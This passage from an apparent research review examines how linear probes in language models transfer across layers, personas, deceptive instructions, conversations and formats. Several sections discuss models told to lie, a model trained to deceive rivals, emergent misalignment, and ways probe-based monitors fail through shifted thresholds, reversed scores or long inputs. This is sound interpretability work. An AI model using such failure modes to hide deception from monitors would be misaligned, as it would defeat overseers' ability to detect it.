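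Kirin proposes that the direction is mostly the same but the signal on the first loop is weak, so a probe trained there estimates the direction badly. Kirin also lists other possible causes, including changes in covariance between loops, signals specific to one loop, and the probes' short training of 60 steps. The third row of the table of forward and backward moves shows that a change in noise alone can produce the same pattern. Training first-loop probes on several times as much data would test Kirin's explanation, because more data should improve transfer if the direction was badly estimated, but not if the first loop encodes the concept differently.

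The backward result is also uncertain. At layer 16, the native probe on the first loop is only 0.15 above chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the transferred probe's loss reaches 0.057, more than a third of that margin. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42 for reasons Kirin could not find, so the real margin may be even smaller.

Three related Ouro models showed the same drop for first-loop probes moved forward. Kirin did not run the backward test on them.

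### Directions that turn within a few layers

Most other cross-layer evidence consists of cosines, and much of it suggests that directions are less stable than in Gilg and colleagues' late block. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the class difference for 17 concepts, including sentiment and deception, across the layers of 29 models. Henry divided each model's layers into segments around the peaks in class separation, then compared the class difference at the start and end of each segment. The average absolute cosine between the two was 0.285.

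Sampling noise explains little of this, because class differences computed from separate halves of the examples had an average cosine of 0.970 at a single layer in seven of the models. Henry notes that this benchmark comes from the layers where the classes separate best, and that estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier. The average also depends on where the segments begin and end, because the direction can turn more over a longer segment.

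If the class difference turns only because layers add new components at right angles to the old one, a cosine of 0.285 means the new part is about 3.4 times as long as the old. A probe for the old part could still work as well as before. Henry's cosines therefore show that the class difference changes, but not that a probe would fail to transfer.

Henry recommends using the direction from a segment's last layer, where it has supposedly settled. In 69% of cases, removing that direction reduced class separation at the final layer more than removing the direction from the segment's peak did. But when Henry compared it with directions from other layers at matched depth, it did better in 53% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage seems to come from choosing a later layer, not from waiting for the direction to settle.

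Directions rotated even faster across layers in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which compares directions for steering how much risk a model takes. In all four models, a direction's cosine with its counterpart was about 0.5 two layers away and close to the value for random directions eight layers away. Directions built from risk-taking personas were an exception and kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers, so the method of finding a direction can matter as much as the distance between layers.

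The individual directions turned, but the pattern of cosines between different directions at the same layer was similar at every depth. This can happen if all the directions turn together. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. After a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is still 0.8, but each is now perpendicular to its original direction. Comparing directions within each layer cannot reveal such a turn.

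Ying and colleagues also compared probes from different datasets within one layer at a time, at layers 20, 33, 50 and 65 of Llama 70B. Their Mahalanobis cosine results fell close to a straight line at all four layers, but this does not establish that the relation holds for a probe moved between layers. Their theorem covers that case, because it holds for any transferred direction, provided that the native probe and the covariance come from the target layer. They did not test it by measurement, for example by applying a truth probe from layer 20 at layer 50.

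### Truth and sentiment

No cross-layer transfer matrix for truth or sentiment probes seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes at every layer of a Llama model, but tested each probe at the layer where it was trained. The reversal they found in early layers suggests that an early truth probe would also do badly on negated statements if moved to a middle layer, though its direction might carry a different signal there.

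For sentiment, the closest evidence to a probe-transfer test is a map of cosine similarities between directions. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) collected activations for stories about 171 emotions in two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At each layer, they looked for the direction that best matched human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, which was usually the first principal component. They also computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same items, regardless of orientation.

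In the Gemma model, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, so the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. But the cosines between pleasantness directions were at most about 0.55 in absolute value, even for neighbouring layers, and the match between the first component and the human ratings collapsed around layer 18. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the space as stable but the axis as unstable.

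Part of the instability may come from the method. The first principal component is the direction along which the emotions vary most, so if another difference grows larger than pleasantness at layer 18, pleasantness can become the second component without changing direction. A separate probe fitted to the human ratings at each layer would not have this problem. Applying each probe at the other layers would show whether its pleasantness direction still ranks the emotions correctly there. Van der Ben and colleagues leave for future work the related question of whether steering vectors carry over between layers.

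## Probes moved between personas, instructions and conversations

Changing the text around a sentence can change a probe's result in three ways, even if the model, the layer and the sentence stay the same. All the scores may shift together, so that the old threshold no longer works. The model may represent the concept along a new direction, which the probe misses. Or the model may classify the sentence differently in the new context, so that a probe that still works gives a different score and appears to fail when checked against the old labels.

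### Predicting another persona's preferences

The preference probes of Gilg and colleagues allow a test of the third possibility, because the same model can play characters with different preferences. As before, each task's preference score, or utility, came from Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The model chose as the default Assistant, with no persona prompt, and as six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. Each persona's labels came from its own choices.

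On new tasks, the Assistant's probe predicted the Assistant's utilities at r = 0.87. The same probe, applied unchanged to activations under the evil persona's prompt, predicted that persona's utilities at r = 0.24.

A correlation of 0.24 on the evil persona is stronger evidence of transfer than its size suggests, because the persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's utilities, whichever persona the model was playing, should get about 0.87 × −0.15, or −0.13. If a persona's utilities instead correlated with the Assistant's at 0.45, this baseline would be about 0.39, and a transferred score of 0.4 would be no evidence that the two share a representation.

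Gilg and colleagues treat the utility correlation as an upper bound for a probe that only predicts the Assistant's preferences, but such a probe could exceed it if its errors happened to match the evil persona's tastes. With these figures, scores that ignored the persona could reach a correlation of 0.37. But to reach even 0.24, the errors would have to correlate at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that the Assistant's utilities do not predict, which seems very unlikely. A more direct control would be to score the tasks without the persona prompt and correlate those scores with the evil persona's utilities.

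Probes trained on one persona and tested on another beat the baseline in all 42 pairings, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The plain cosines between the seven probes averaged only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Noise in the fits may explain part of why the cosines are so low, but refitting the Assistant's probe without one of its five sources of tasks still gave a cosine of at least 0.71 with the original.

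The probes transfer only partially between personas. Across pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's scores correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona the model was playing, and at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. The slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's was the reverse. Perhaps the slacker's choices depend mostly on how much work a task takes, which a probe can read from the task without detecting preference.

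Training on several personas makes such shortcuts less useful. With the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a held-out persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Some of this gain would occur even without a shared representation, because the average of four personas' tastes predicts a fifth's better than one persona's tastes do. If every pair of personas' utilities correlated at 0.2, the average of four would correlate with a fifth at 0.32, a gain of 0.12. The observed gain of 0.22 is larger, but a fair comparison would use how well the training personas' actual average utilities predict those of each held-out persona.

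The Assistant's direction also affects what the other personas do. When Gilg and colleagues used it to steer the choice between two tasks, the average chance of choosing the favoured task across the six personas went from about 5% at one end of the steering range to 95% at the other. In open-ended replies, steering raised the evil persona's evil rating from 3.1 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's at the bottom of the scale. These results fit a direction that represents something like "what this character favours".

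### The sign flip on harmful tasks

In a second experiment, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They inserted a compliant reply after each request and read the probe at the end of it. On average, harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default Assistant and 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

The persona prompt also changes the text, so a probe that detected only what the conversation was about might flip too. To check this, the researchers put the same conversations through a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. They then trained a probe on those vectors to predict the same utilities. This probe's difference was −3.23 under the Assistant and −1.01 under the evil persona, so its sign did not flip.

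The encoder's difference still shrank by more than two thirds, which suggests that the wording of the prompt accounts for some of the change in Gemma. The flip also appeared in only one of four settings. In the other three, the end of the user's message in Gemma and both positions in a larger Qwen model, the gap narrowed without changing sign. The control gives no such support for truth, because an instruction to lie also reversed the encoder probe's ranking of true and false statements. A similar reversal in Gemma could therefore come from the text alone.

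Smaller changes of preference provide cleaner evidence. When the researchers added a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or its opposite, the change in the probe's score for a task about cheese correlated closely with the change in how often the model chose it (r = 0.95 across such tasks). Because the choices were measured independently of the probe, they support the conclusion that the direction stayed useful while the model's assessment changed.

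### Personas trained into the weights

Probes barely transferred between the default and sadistic personas when Gilg and colleagues trained the sadistic persona into the weights of Qwen-3.5-122B. The default probe predicted the sadist's utilities at r = −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the default utilities at r = +0.05. Probes tested on the persona they were trained on reached 0.94 and 0.71, so a lack of signal does not explain the failure.

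Gilg and colleagues suggest that training gave the model a partly separate set of preferences. But they compare these scores with those of the prompted personas on Gemma, not with the correlation between the sadist's utilities and the default's. The sadist ranked harmful requests highest and maths lowest, roughly the reverse of the default. If the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.5, a score of −0.10 would exceed that baseline by about as much as the Assistant's probe exceeded the baseline for the evil persona.

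Probes can also transfer to personas trained into the weights. The researchers tested eleven characters that another team had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, with no persona prompt. At the best layer for each character, the default probe's predictions correlated better with the character's utilities than the default persona's utilities did. For one misaligned character, the correlation was 0.25 for the probe's predictions and −0.14 for the default persona's utilities.

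Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured truth probes on Llama 70B before and after three kinds of training. The first used replies in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. The second was a more elaborate method called Open Character Training. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the table, scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The last column shows how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged.

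| Training | Cosine with the original truth probe | Rise in score of false claims | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character replies | 0.82 to 0.97 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.40 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 0.28 | 56% |

The false claims in the first two rows are ones the historical figure would have believed. The rise in the third row is for claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, because the cosine in the first row comes from the same kind of fit and stays high. The native probe's direction therefore rotated under emergent misalignment. But scores rose at least as much on the original probe as on the native one, so the rotation doesn't explain the increase. The model's assessment of these claims seems to have changed as well.

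### Instructions to lie

An instruction to lie is a harder case, because it changes the model's answer but may not change its assessment of whether a statement is true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements correctly, to judge them incorrectly, or to judge them with no mention of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. The researchers trained probes to predict the answer the model was supposed to give, and these worked under all three instructions.

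Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, and their deceptive labels are the truth labels reversed. They conclude that one boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer across instructions, and that the model's factual signal therefore survives the instruction to lie. But each probe would separate the two classes equally well whichever one was called "true", so its accuracy can't show which way the direction points. If a single boundary did predict the instructed answer under both instructions, it would be tracking that answer rather than the truth.

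A transfer test would show whether the activations represent truth or the answer the model is about to give. If they represent truth along the same direction under both instructions, the truthful probe would have an AUROC near 0 when scored on the deceptive instruction's labels. If they represent the upcoming answer, the AUROC would be near 1.

The same study found that average activations under the deceptive instruction moved away from those under the truthful one, mostly between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A shift in the average over all statements could make a probe's threshold wrong without changing how the probe ranks the statements. The results therefore do not show whether the direction moved or the represented content changed. The labels are also only approximate, since Llama still judged 32% of negated statements correctly when told to lie.

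### Drift over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to tell correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. They tested the first probe after a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives reversed answers. The probe then ranked incorrect answers above correct ones. The researchers suspected that it had learned which answer was appropriate in context, so they trained a second probe on questions with and without the exchange, labelling the answers by factual correctness in both cases.

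They then replayed conversations that other systems had written as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table compares the model's accuracy with the probe's ranking, using the first probe for the top row and the second for the others.

| Questions about | Context | Model's accuracy, no context | Model's accuracy in context | Probe's ranking in context |
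|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Opposite day | 99% | 12% | Reversed |
| General facts | Consciousness | 99% | 95% | Kept |
| General facts | Chakras | 99% | 95% | Kept |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Reversed |
| Chakras | Chakras | 78% | 0% | Reversed |

The best explanation for the reversals is that the direction kept working, but the model changed which answers it treated as right, and only on the topic of the conversation. If the direction had turned for the whole conversation, the results on general facts would have been disrupted too. A moved threshold can't explain the reversals either, because the researchers compared each question's right and wrong answers with each other, not with a threshold.

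The probe seems to have tracked the role the model was playing, so the result need not mean that the model came to believe in chakras. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the ranking switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. It changed much less after science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier replies partly restored the ranking. Training on opposite day had made the second probe robust to one kind of role-play, but apparently not to role-play in general.

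Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes in truth scores under historical personas, possibly because they probed a claim in the user's message. Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own "yes" or "no", where the role matters more for the text that follows.

### Conversation format and input length

A change of format can make a probe less accurate even without a persona. Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on plain text and tested them on the same kind of statements in a chat template. At layer 56 of Llama 70B, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.98 for a probe trained in the chat format. They attribute the difference between the formats to a shift in the scores. This is largely right for layer 56, but a shift cannot explain the AUROC gap of about 0.06. At layers 24 to 30, the transferred probe performed at chance, so more than the threshold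 had changed.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned true and false statements into short exchanges with an assistant and read the activations at the last token. Probes trained on statements worked well on exchanges that ended with the true or false answer, but poorly when small talk followed it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centred the activations separately for each format and topic, so a shifted threshold was not the cause.

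The last token may have carried little information about the lie once the conversation had moved on. In two-dimensional plots along the short conversations' main directions, the longer conversations covered a much smaller area than the short ones, which fits this explanation. A high native score on the longer conversations would suggest that the lie was represented along a new direction, and a low score that the information was missing.

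Probes transferred much better from short conversations to long ones when every conversation ended with the same request, which asked the model whether the conversation contained a lie. A closing request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from ending every text in the same way. The rest probably comes from the question about lying, which makes the model work out an answer near the token where the probe reads it. Keeman's emotion probes, read just before the model named the emotion, may have had the same advantage.

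A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a concept in a very long text, even if its direction still detects the relevant tokens. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 2 and the rest score 0. The average is 1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.001 in one of 100,000, which is too low to pass a threshold set on short texts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests probes on inputs of up to a million tokens. Its attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, handled such inputs when trained on long examples, at 22 times the cost. One alternative design averages token scores within a moving window and takes the highest average. Another came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs. Trained only on short inputs, the AlphaEvolve design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained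 on long ones. This is good evidence that what a probe learns from short inputs can work on long ones if the scores are combined suitably.

Taking the highest window score also creates a threshold problem, because the maximum of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of windows. The largest of 10 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

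### What a reversed score tracks

A short formula shows why a reversed score is ambiguous. Let $a$ be the probe's AUROC against the model's current assessment of each sentence. Let $p$ be the share of sentences on which that assessment agrees with the researcher's labels, the same in both classes. If the probe's scores depend on the labels only through the assessment, then

$$\text{AUROC against the labels} = 0.5 + (a - 0.5)(2p - 1)$$

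With $a$ at 0.95, the AUROC is 0.95 when the model agrees with every label, 0.5 when it agrees with half and 0.14 when it agrees with a tenth, although the probe tracks the model's assessment equally well in all three cases. But an AUROC of 0.14 could also mean that the model's assessment stayed the same and the direction reversed. Distinguishing these two explanations requires measuring $p$ without the probe.

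In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) prompts a model with a secret, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The truth and the required answer have identical labels on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials could be detecting either. Because the two are opposites on rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer always add up to 1 there.

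In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the ally-trained probe had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. Equivalently, it detected the required answer with an AUROC of 0.994, so the low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the secret or had reversed its code. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true secret perfectly from the same activations, which shows that the information was still there. This joint probe had more training data and may be picking up a copy of the prompt, so its success does not prove that one direction carries the truth in both settings.

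A second experiment shows the same effect without changing the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for the same game. Under one instruction, a probe trained on that instruction's ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained under a reference instruction had 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally trials. Because they were tested on the same rival activations, the reversal came from what the first probe had learned. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an AUROC of about 0.28 for its expectation-inverted probe, and that reversal may have the same cause.

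Test cases are most useful when the candidate explanations predict different labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and untruthfully when "Bob" does. It scores probes only on questions where Alice and Bob would disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means that a probe tracks the truth and 0 means that it tracks Bob's answers. Probes trained in Alice's contexts still tracked the truth in Bob's, even though the model's output did not. These results come from the earliest layers where the information was clearly readable. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the truth correctly at earlier layers and reversed only later, so a reversal at the last layer is weak evidence about the layers before it.

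The model's own answers are not enough to establish what it now represents, because a model that is lying or playing a part gives answers that differ from its assessment. Sturgeon and colleagues' challenges provide better evidence, since they test whether the model defends a claim after asserting it. Among the historical personas, a statement's probe score predicted whether the model would defend it, but the average correlation was only 0.21. The correlation must be low partly because each claim was tested only once. Repeating such challenges after the chakras conversation would help show whether the reversed scores reflected a changed assessment or only the role.

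## What high and low transfer allow one to conclude

When a probe transfers well, researchers often conclude that the model represents the concept along the same direction in both contexts. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The transferred probe separates positive from negative examples in the target context.
2. It succeeds because the target activations vary with the label along the probe's direction.
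3. What varies along that direction is the concept, not something that merely accompanies it.
4. So the concept lies along the same direction in both contexts.

A high transfer score supports the first two steps, but the claim that the concept itself is what varies needs separate evidence. Even with that evidence, the conclusion goes further than the premises justify.

### What the score itself establishes

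An AUROC above 0.5 is evidence that the probe separates the classes only if chance is unlikely to explain it. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 0.06 and reaches 0.6 about 4% of the time. A transfer matrix for ten datasets has 90 off-diagonal cells, so about four of them would reach 0.6 by chance even if no probe transferred.

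If a transferred probe really separates the classes in the target data, the activations there must vary with the label along the probe's direction, because a linear probe's output depends on nothing else. But this condition is weak, since any probe less than 90 degrees from the difference between the target's class means gives positive examples a higher average output than negative ones. Accuracy close to that of a probe trained on the target data is better evidence of a shared direction, provided that the classes overlap enough for a probe with a different direction to be less accurate.

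### When both datasets contain the same confound

Suppose one dataset contains statements about cities and another contains statements about medicines, and in both the true statements tend to be longer. The model represents length along the same axis in both datasets. It represents truth along a second axis for cities and a third for medicines, so the datasets share no truth direction. If the true and false classes differ by 2 along each relevant axis and the spread is 1, the class difference is (2, 2, 0) for cities and (2, 0, 2) for medicines. The table shows AUROCs on the medicine statements, with a native probe refitted for each row.

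| Medicine statements | Length alone | Probe from cities | Native probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| True and false matched for length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The transferred probe's 0.84 and the cosine of 0.5 both come entirely from length, so the cosine doesn't reveal the problem. Leaving one dataset out of a larger collection wouldn't reveal it either if true statements were longer in every dataset.

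The simplest check is to measure how well the suspected confound predicts the label by itself. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) did this in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* for probes that detect hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce. On three datasets, answer length had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, while the probes averaged 0.95. Removing the effect of length changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probes do not detect length.

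A baseline probe on a separate text encoder can test for many possible confounds at once. In one comparison by Gilg and colleagues, this baseline distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than their preference probe did. The preference probe's success on those requests is therefore little evidence that it reads the model's preferences. However, an encoder can also represent the concept itself, so a strong baseline doesn't prove that the original probe relied on superficial features.

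The most informative test uses data in which the concept and the confound predict opposite results. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) varies the stated penalties for false negatives and false positives. Raising one penalty should push a decision the opposite way from raising the other. If a direction learned from false-negative penalties represents this trade-off, it should therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 at identifying larger false-positive penalties. If it represents only the size of the penalty, its AUROC should be above 0.5 for both types, so high transfer would be evidence against the trade-off interpretation.

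Research on detecting machine-written text shows how difficult it is to exclude every confound. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 datasets from four benchmarks. They tested each probe on the other datasets in its benchmark, and the average AUROC for each target dataset ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The probe directions were closely aligned within benchmarks and moderately aligned across them. Quaremba and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared direction for machine-written text, reasoning that a genuine signal should transfer where an artefact would not. But an artefact would also transfer if it were common to a benchmark's datasets, which may share methods of prompting, cleaning and formatting.

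Text probability is an obvious confound, but it does not explain Quaremba and colleagues' results. Machine-written text is often more probable than human text, but on the four datasets built around different writing tasks, probability alone had an AUROC of only 0.43 to 0.52, while the transferred probes reached 0.81 to 0.95. The probes also gave higher scores to texts with more AI editing, which an artefact of the training data would not obviously cause. A shared signal is therefore plausible, though the researchers acknowledge that confounds remain possible and that they have not established a universal direction.

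### What an untrained model can do

A probe may also succeed because the activations contain so many features that some combination of them predicts almost anything. In Kutluozen and colleagues' mathematical version of this argument, a network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function. A linear probe can therefore read a quantity from a network that has learned nothing about it.

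In drawn scenes of people and animals, linear probes for the figures' positions had an $R^2$ of 0.91 on a trained vision model, 0.66 on an untrained copy, and 0.995 on the raw pixels of shrunken images. High accuracy within one drawing style is therefore no evidence that training gave the model a representation of position.

Transfer between the two styles separated the trained model from the untrained ones much better. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other for the trained model, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for the untrained ones. The trained model kept roughly 40% to 56% of its within-style correlation, and the untrained ones kept about a tenth. These figures are lower than the average of 0.65 mentioned earlier, which came from a different readout of the same model and a different penalty on the probe's weights.

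But probes do not always transfer better on trained models than on untrained ones. Probes on an untrained version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, transferred almost as well as probes on the trained version (0.31 against 0.34). Probes on an untrained ResNet-50, an older kind of vision network, transferred better than those on the trained version (0.46 against 0.27). In a simulation with 1,024 features, a probe on an untrained network had an $R^2$ of 0.89 even outside the range of positions the probe was trained on. Transfer therefore has to be measured separately on the untrained version of each model.

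These results come from vision models, but the same check makes sense for language models. An untrained language model gives each token its own random vector, so a probe on it could still learn that "awful" is negative and apply this to any dataset that contains the word.

### One direction among several

Even if the concept itself explains the transfer, it may have more than one direction. Gilg and colleagues tested this for their preference probe in Gemma by repeatedly projecting out each probe's direction before training the next.

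Before any directions were removed, the probe's predictions correlated with preferences at 0.87 on new tasks from familiar topics and at 0.83 on topics left out of training. Removing directions barely changed the correlation on familiar topics, but the correlation on left-out topics collapsed after a single removal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that several directions predict preferences but only the original one generalises across topics, while the later ones pick up topic-specific confounds. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset as evidence that a direction is stable.

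Another direction might have transferred despite the collapse. As in the earlier example from LessWrong, several axes could carry copies of one signal. Each would transfer to a new topic until removing their sum erased the signal from all of them.

Another result suggests that the second direction is more than a topic confound. Across about 20 persona prompts, it predicted the personas' preferences almost as well as the original direction, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Topic information could still have helped if the tasks came from familiar topics. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with these properties exists, and successful transfer supports that claim better than it supports the claim that there is only one such direction.

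### Readable without being used

A model can represent a concept in the same way in two contexts without using the probe's direction to decide what to do. The preference probe predicted choices better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma-3-27B (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874). But when Gilg and colleagues steered each model from one end of the range to the other, the chance of choosing the favoured task changed by 0.94 in Gemma and only 0.06 in Qwen.

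The Qwen experiment covered only ten pairs of tasks, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested. Much stronger steering did not help either. The choice of layers may still explain part of the difference between the models. Steering worked in Gemma between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network, while the six layers tested in Qwen included one at 25% and one at 50%, but none in between. Qwen also processes each token with only some of its subnetworks, called experts, which may make steering with a single direction less effective.

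Unlike adding to the direction, removing it from Gemma rarely changed the model's choice, which stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction left the choice the same in only 75% to 97% of pairs. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its choice over other directions. It may also be that the probe's direction has little overlap with directions in which the activations have large irrelevant components, so removing it disturbs the activations less than removing a random direction does. In either case, steering along the direction can control the choice, but the model does not need that direction to choose.

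### The case for transfer and the case for more

Gilg and colleagues treat transfer as better evidence than plain cosine, because many different weight vectors can read the same feature. Their persona probes transferred despite being nearly perpendicular, and Gilg and colleagues call this shared behaviour "the substantive evidence". Results from Ying and colleagues and from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* support this view, since plain cosine predicted transfer much less well than the correlation between probe scores did. Transfer is also what matters to someone who wants a detector to work in a new context, and the angle is useful to them only for predicting transfer.

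Azizian and colleagues want to compare the probes' geometry as well as their transfer accuracy, because they use the angles between truth probes to explain why transfer fails. These angles can also reveal a rotation that transfer accuracy misses when the classes are far apart. But the cosine of the angle between two probes also reflects the probes' confounds and estimation noise, so it doesn't measure the model's representation any more directly than transfer accuracy does.

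Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much of the activations' variance a concept explains by predicting the activations from the concept, the reverse of ordinary probing. Figure positions explained 19% of the variance in the trained vision model and 2% in the untrained one, a much larger gap than ordinary probing found. On a simpler set of images, however, the known factors explained 11% in the trained model and 67% in the untrained one, so a large share does not prove that the model learned the concept. A concept that explains little of the variance can still be important. For example, the hallucination signal that Lee, Seo and Lim detect accounts for less than 3%.

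A claim about what the model uses needs causal evidence. Gilg and colleagues accept this, and call their direction evaluative because it predicts choices, follows changes in preference, and alters choices when used for steering. But transfer with suitable baselines is the best single test of whether a concept is readable in the same way in two contexts, and a failure to steer does not refute the claim that it is.

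### How high a cosine can be

A cosine of 1 is the wrong standard for two probes trained on limited data, because noise makes them point in somewhat different directions even if the true direction is the same. The split-half cosine, between probes trained on separate halves of one dataset, shows how large this effect is. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for difference-of-means probes:

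$$\text{split-half cosine} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per class before splitting, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation of a single dimension. The result, which Varshney calls a noise floor, acts as an upper limit on the cosine one can expect.

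The formula is the average dot product of the two halves' estimated class differences, divided by their average squared length. Each half has $n/2$ examples per class, so its estimate has a noise variance of $4\sigma^2/n$ in every dimension, where $\sigma$ is that standard deviation. This noise adds $4d\sigma^2/n$ to each squared length. It adds nothing on average to the dot product, which stays at $\rho^2\sigma^2$, because the noise in the two halves is independent.

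With 512 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions and a $\rho$ of 3, the expected cosine between the two halves' probes is only 0.22. Each probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.84, so noise alone can produce a low cosine with good transfer. Probes trained on two full datasets of this size would be less noisy, with an expected cosine of 0.36. In general, a split-half cosine of $c$ corresponds to an expected cosine of $2c/(1+c)$ between probes trained on full-sized datasets.

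A cosine near 1 can also indicate a real change if the ceiling, the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the same data, is even higher. Varshney compared directions for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model before and after storing its weights with fewer bits. With four-bit weights, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965. Directions from two halves of the data within the four-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across random splits, so the direction had changed by more than noise could explain. With eight-bit weights, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no change.

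When the two contexts have different amounts of noise, one can combine their ceilings by taking the square root of their product, as Vicidomini does for a related comparison. Reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, for example, give a ceiling of 0.85. Dividing the observed agreement by this ceiling corrects for noise, but Vicidomini advises reporting both the observed and corrected figures because a low ceiling magnifies errors.

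### Four combinations of cosine and transfer

In the table below, a cosine is high if it is close to the split-half ceiling. Transfer is high if performance is close to the native probe's, and low if performance is near chance. A score well below chance indicates a reversed ranking, which has the separate explanations given earlier.

| Plain cosine | Transfer | Possible explanations | Measurements that separate them |
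|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The concept has a shared direction; both datasets contain the same confound; the input alone is enough | Match or reverse the confound; run a text-only or untrained-model baseline; leave out a different kind of context |
| Low | High | The probes differ only where activations hardly vary; the estimates are noisy; the classes are far apart; a confound transfers | Split-half cosine; score correlation with the native probe; harder examples; the same baselines |
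| High | Low | The threshold has moved; the target has more noise along the probe; the target signal is weak | Refit only the threshold; native AUROC; score correlation |
| Low | Low | The directions are separate; both probes missed a shared one; the signal is weak; the labels mean different things | Native AUROC; split-half cosine; a joint probe tested on a left-out context; the same items in both contexts |

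When cosine is low but transfer is high, the correlation between the two probes' scores on target data is especially useful. If the correlation is near 1, the probes differ only in ways that hardly affect the scores. If it is clearly lower, the probe has rotated in a way that affects the scores, and the wide separation between the classes may be keeping transfer accuracy high anyway. The native probe should be trained on different examples from those used to compute the correlation, because overfitting could otherwise distort the result.

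When two probes' directions have a high cosine similarity but transfer accuracy is poor, the first step is to refit the threshold. In Varshney's tests on artificial data, adding a constant to the scores lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.55 without changing the AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that fully retraining the probe would have recovered. When Varshney weakened the signal along the probe, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. If the AUROC is also low, the threshold cannot be the only problem.

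### Supplied and generated answers to the same questions

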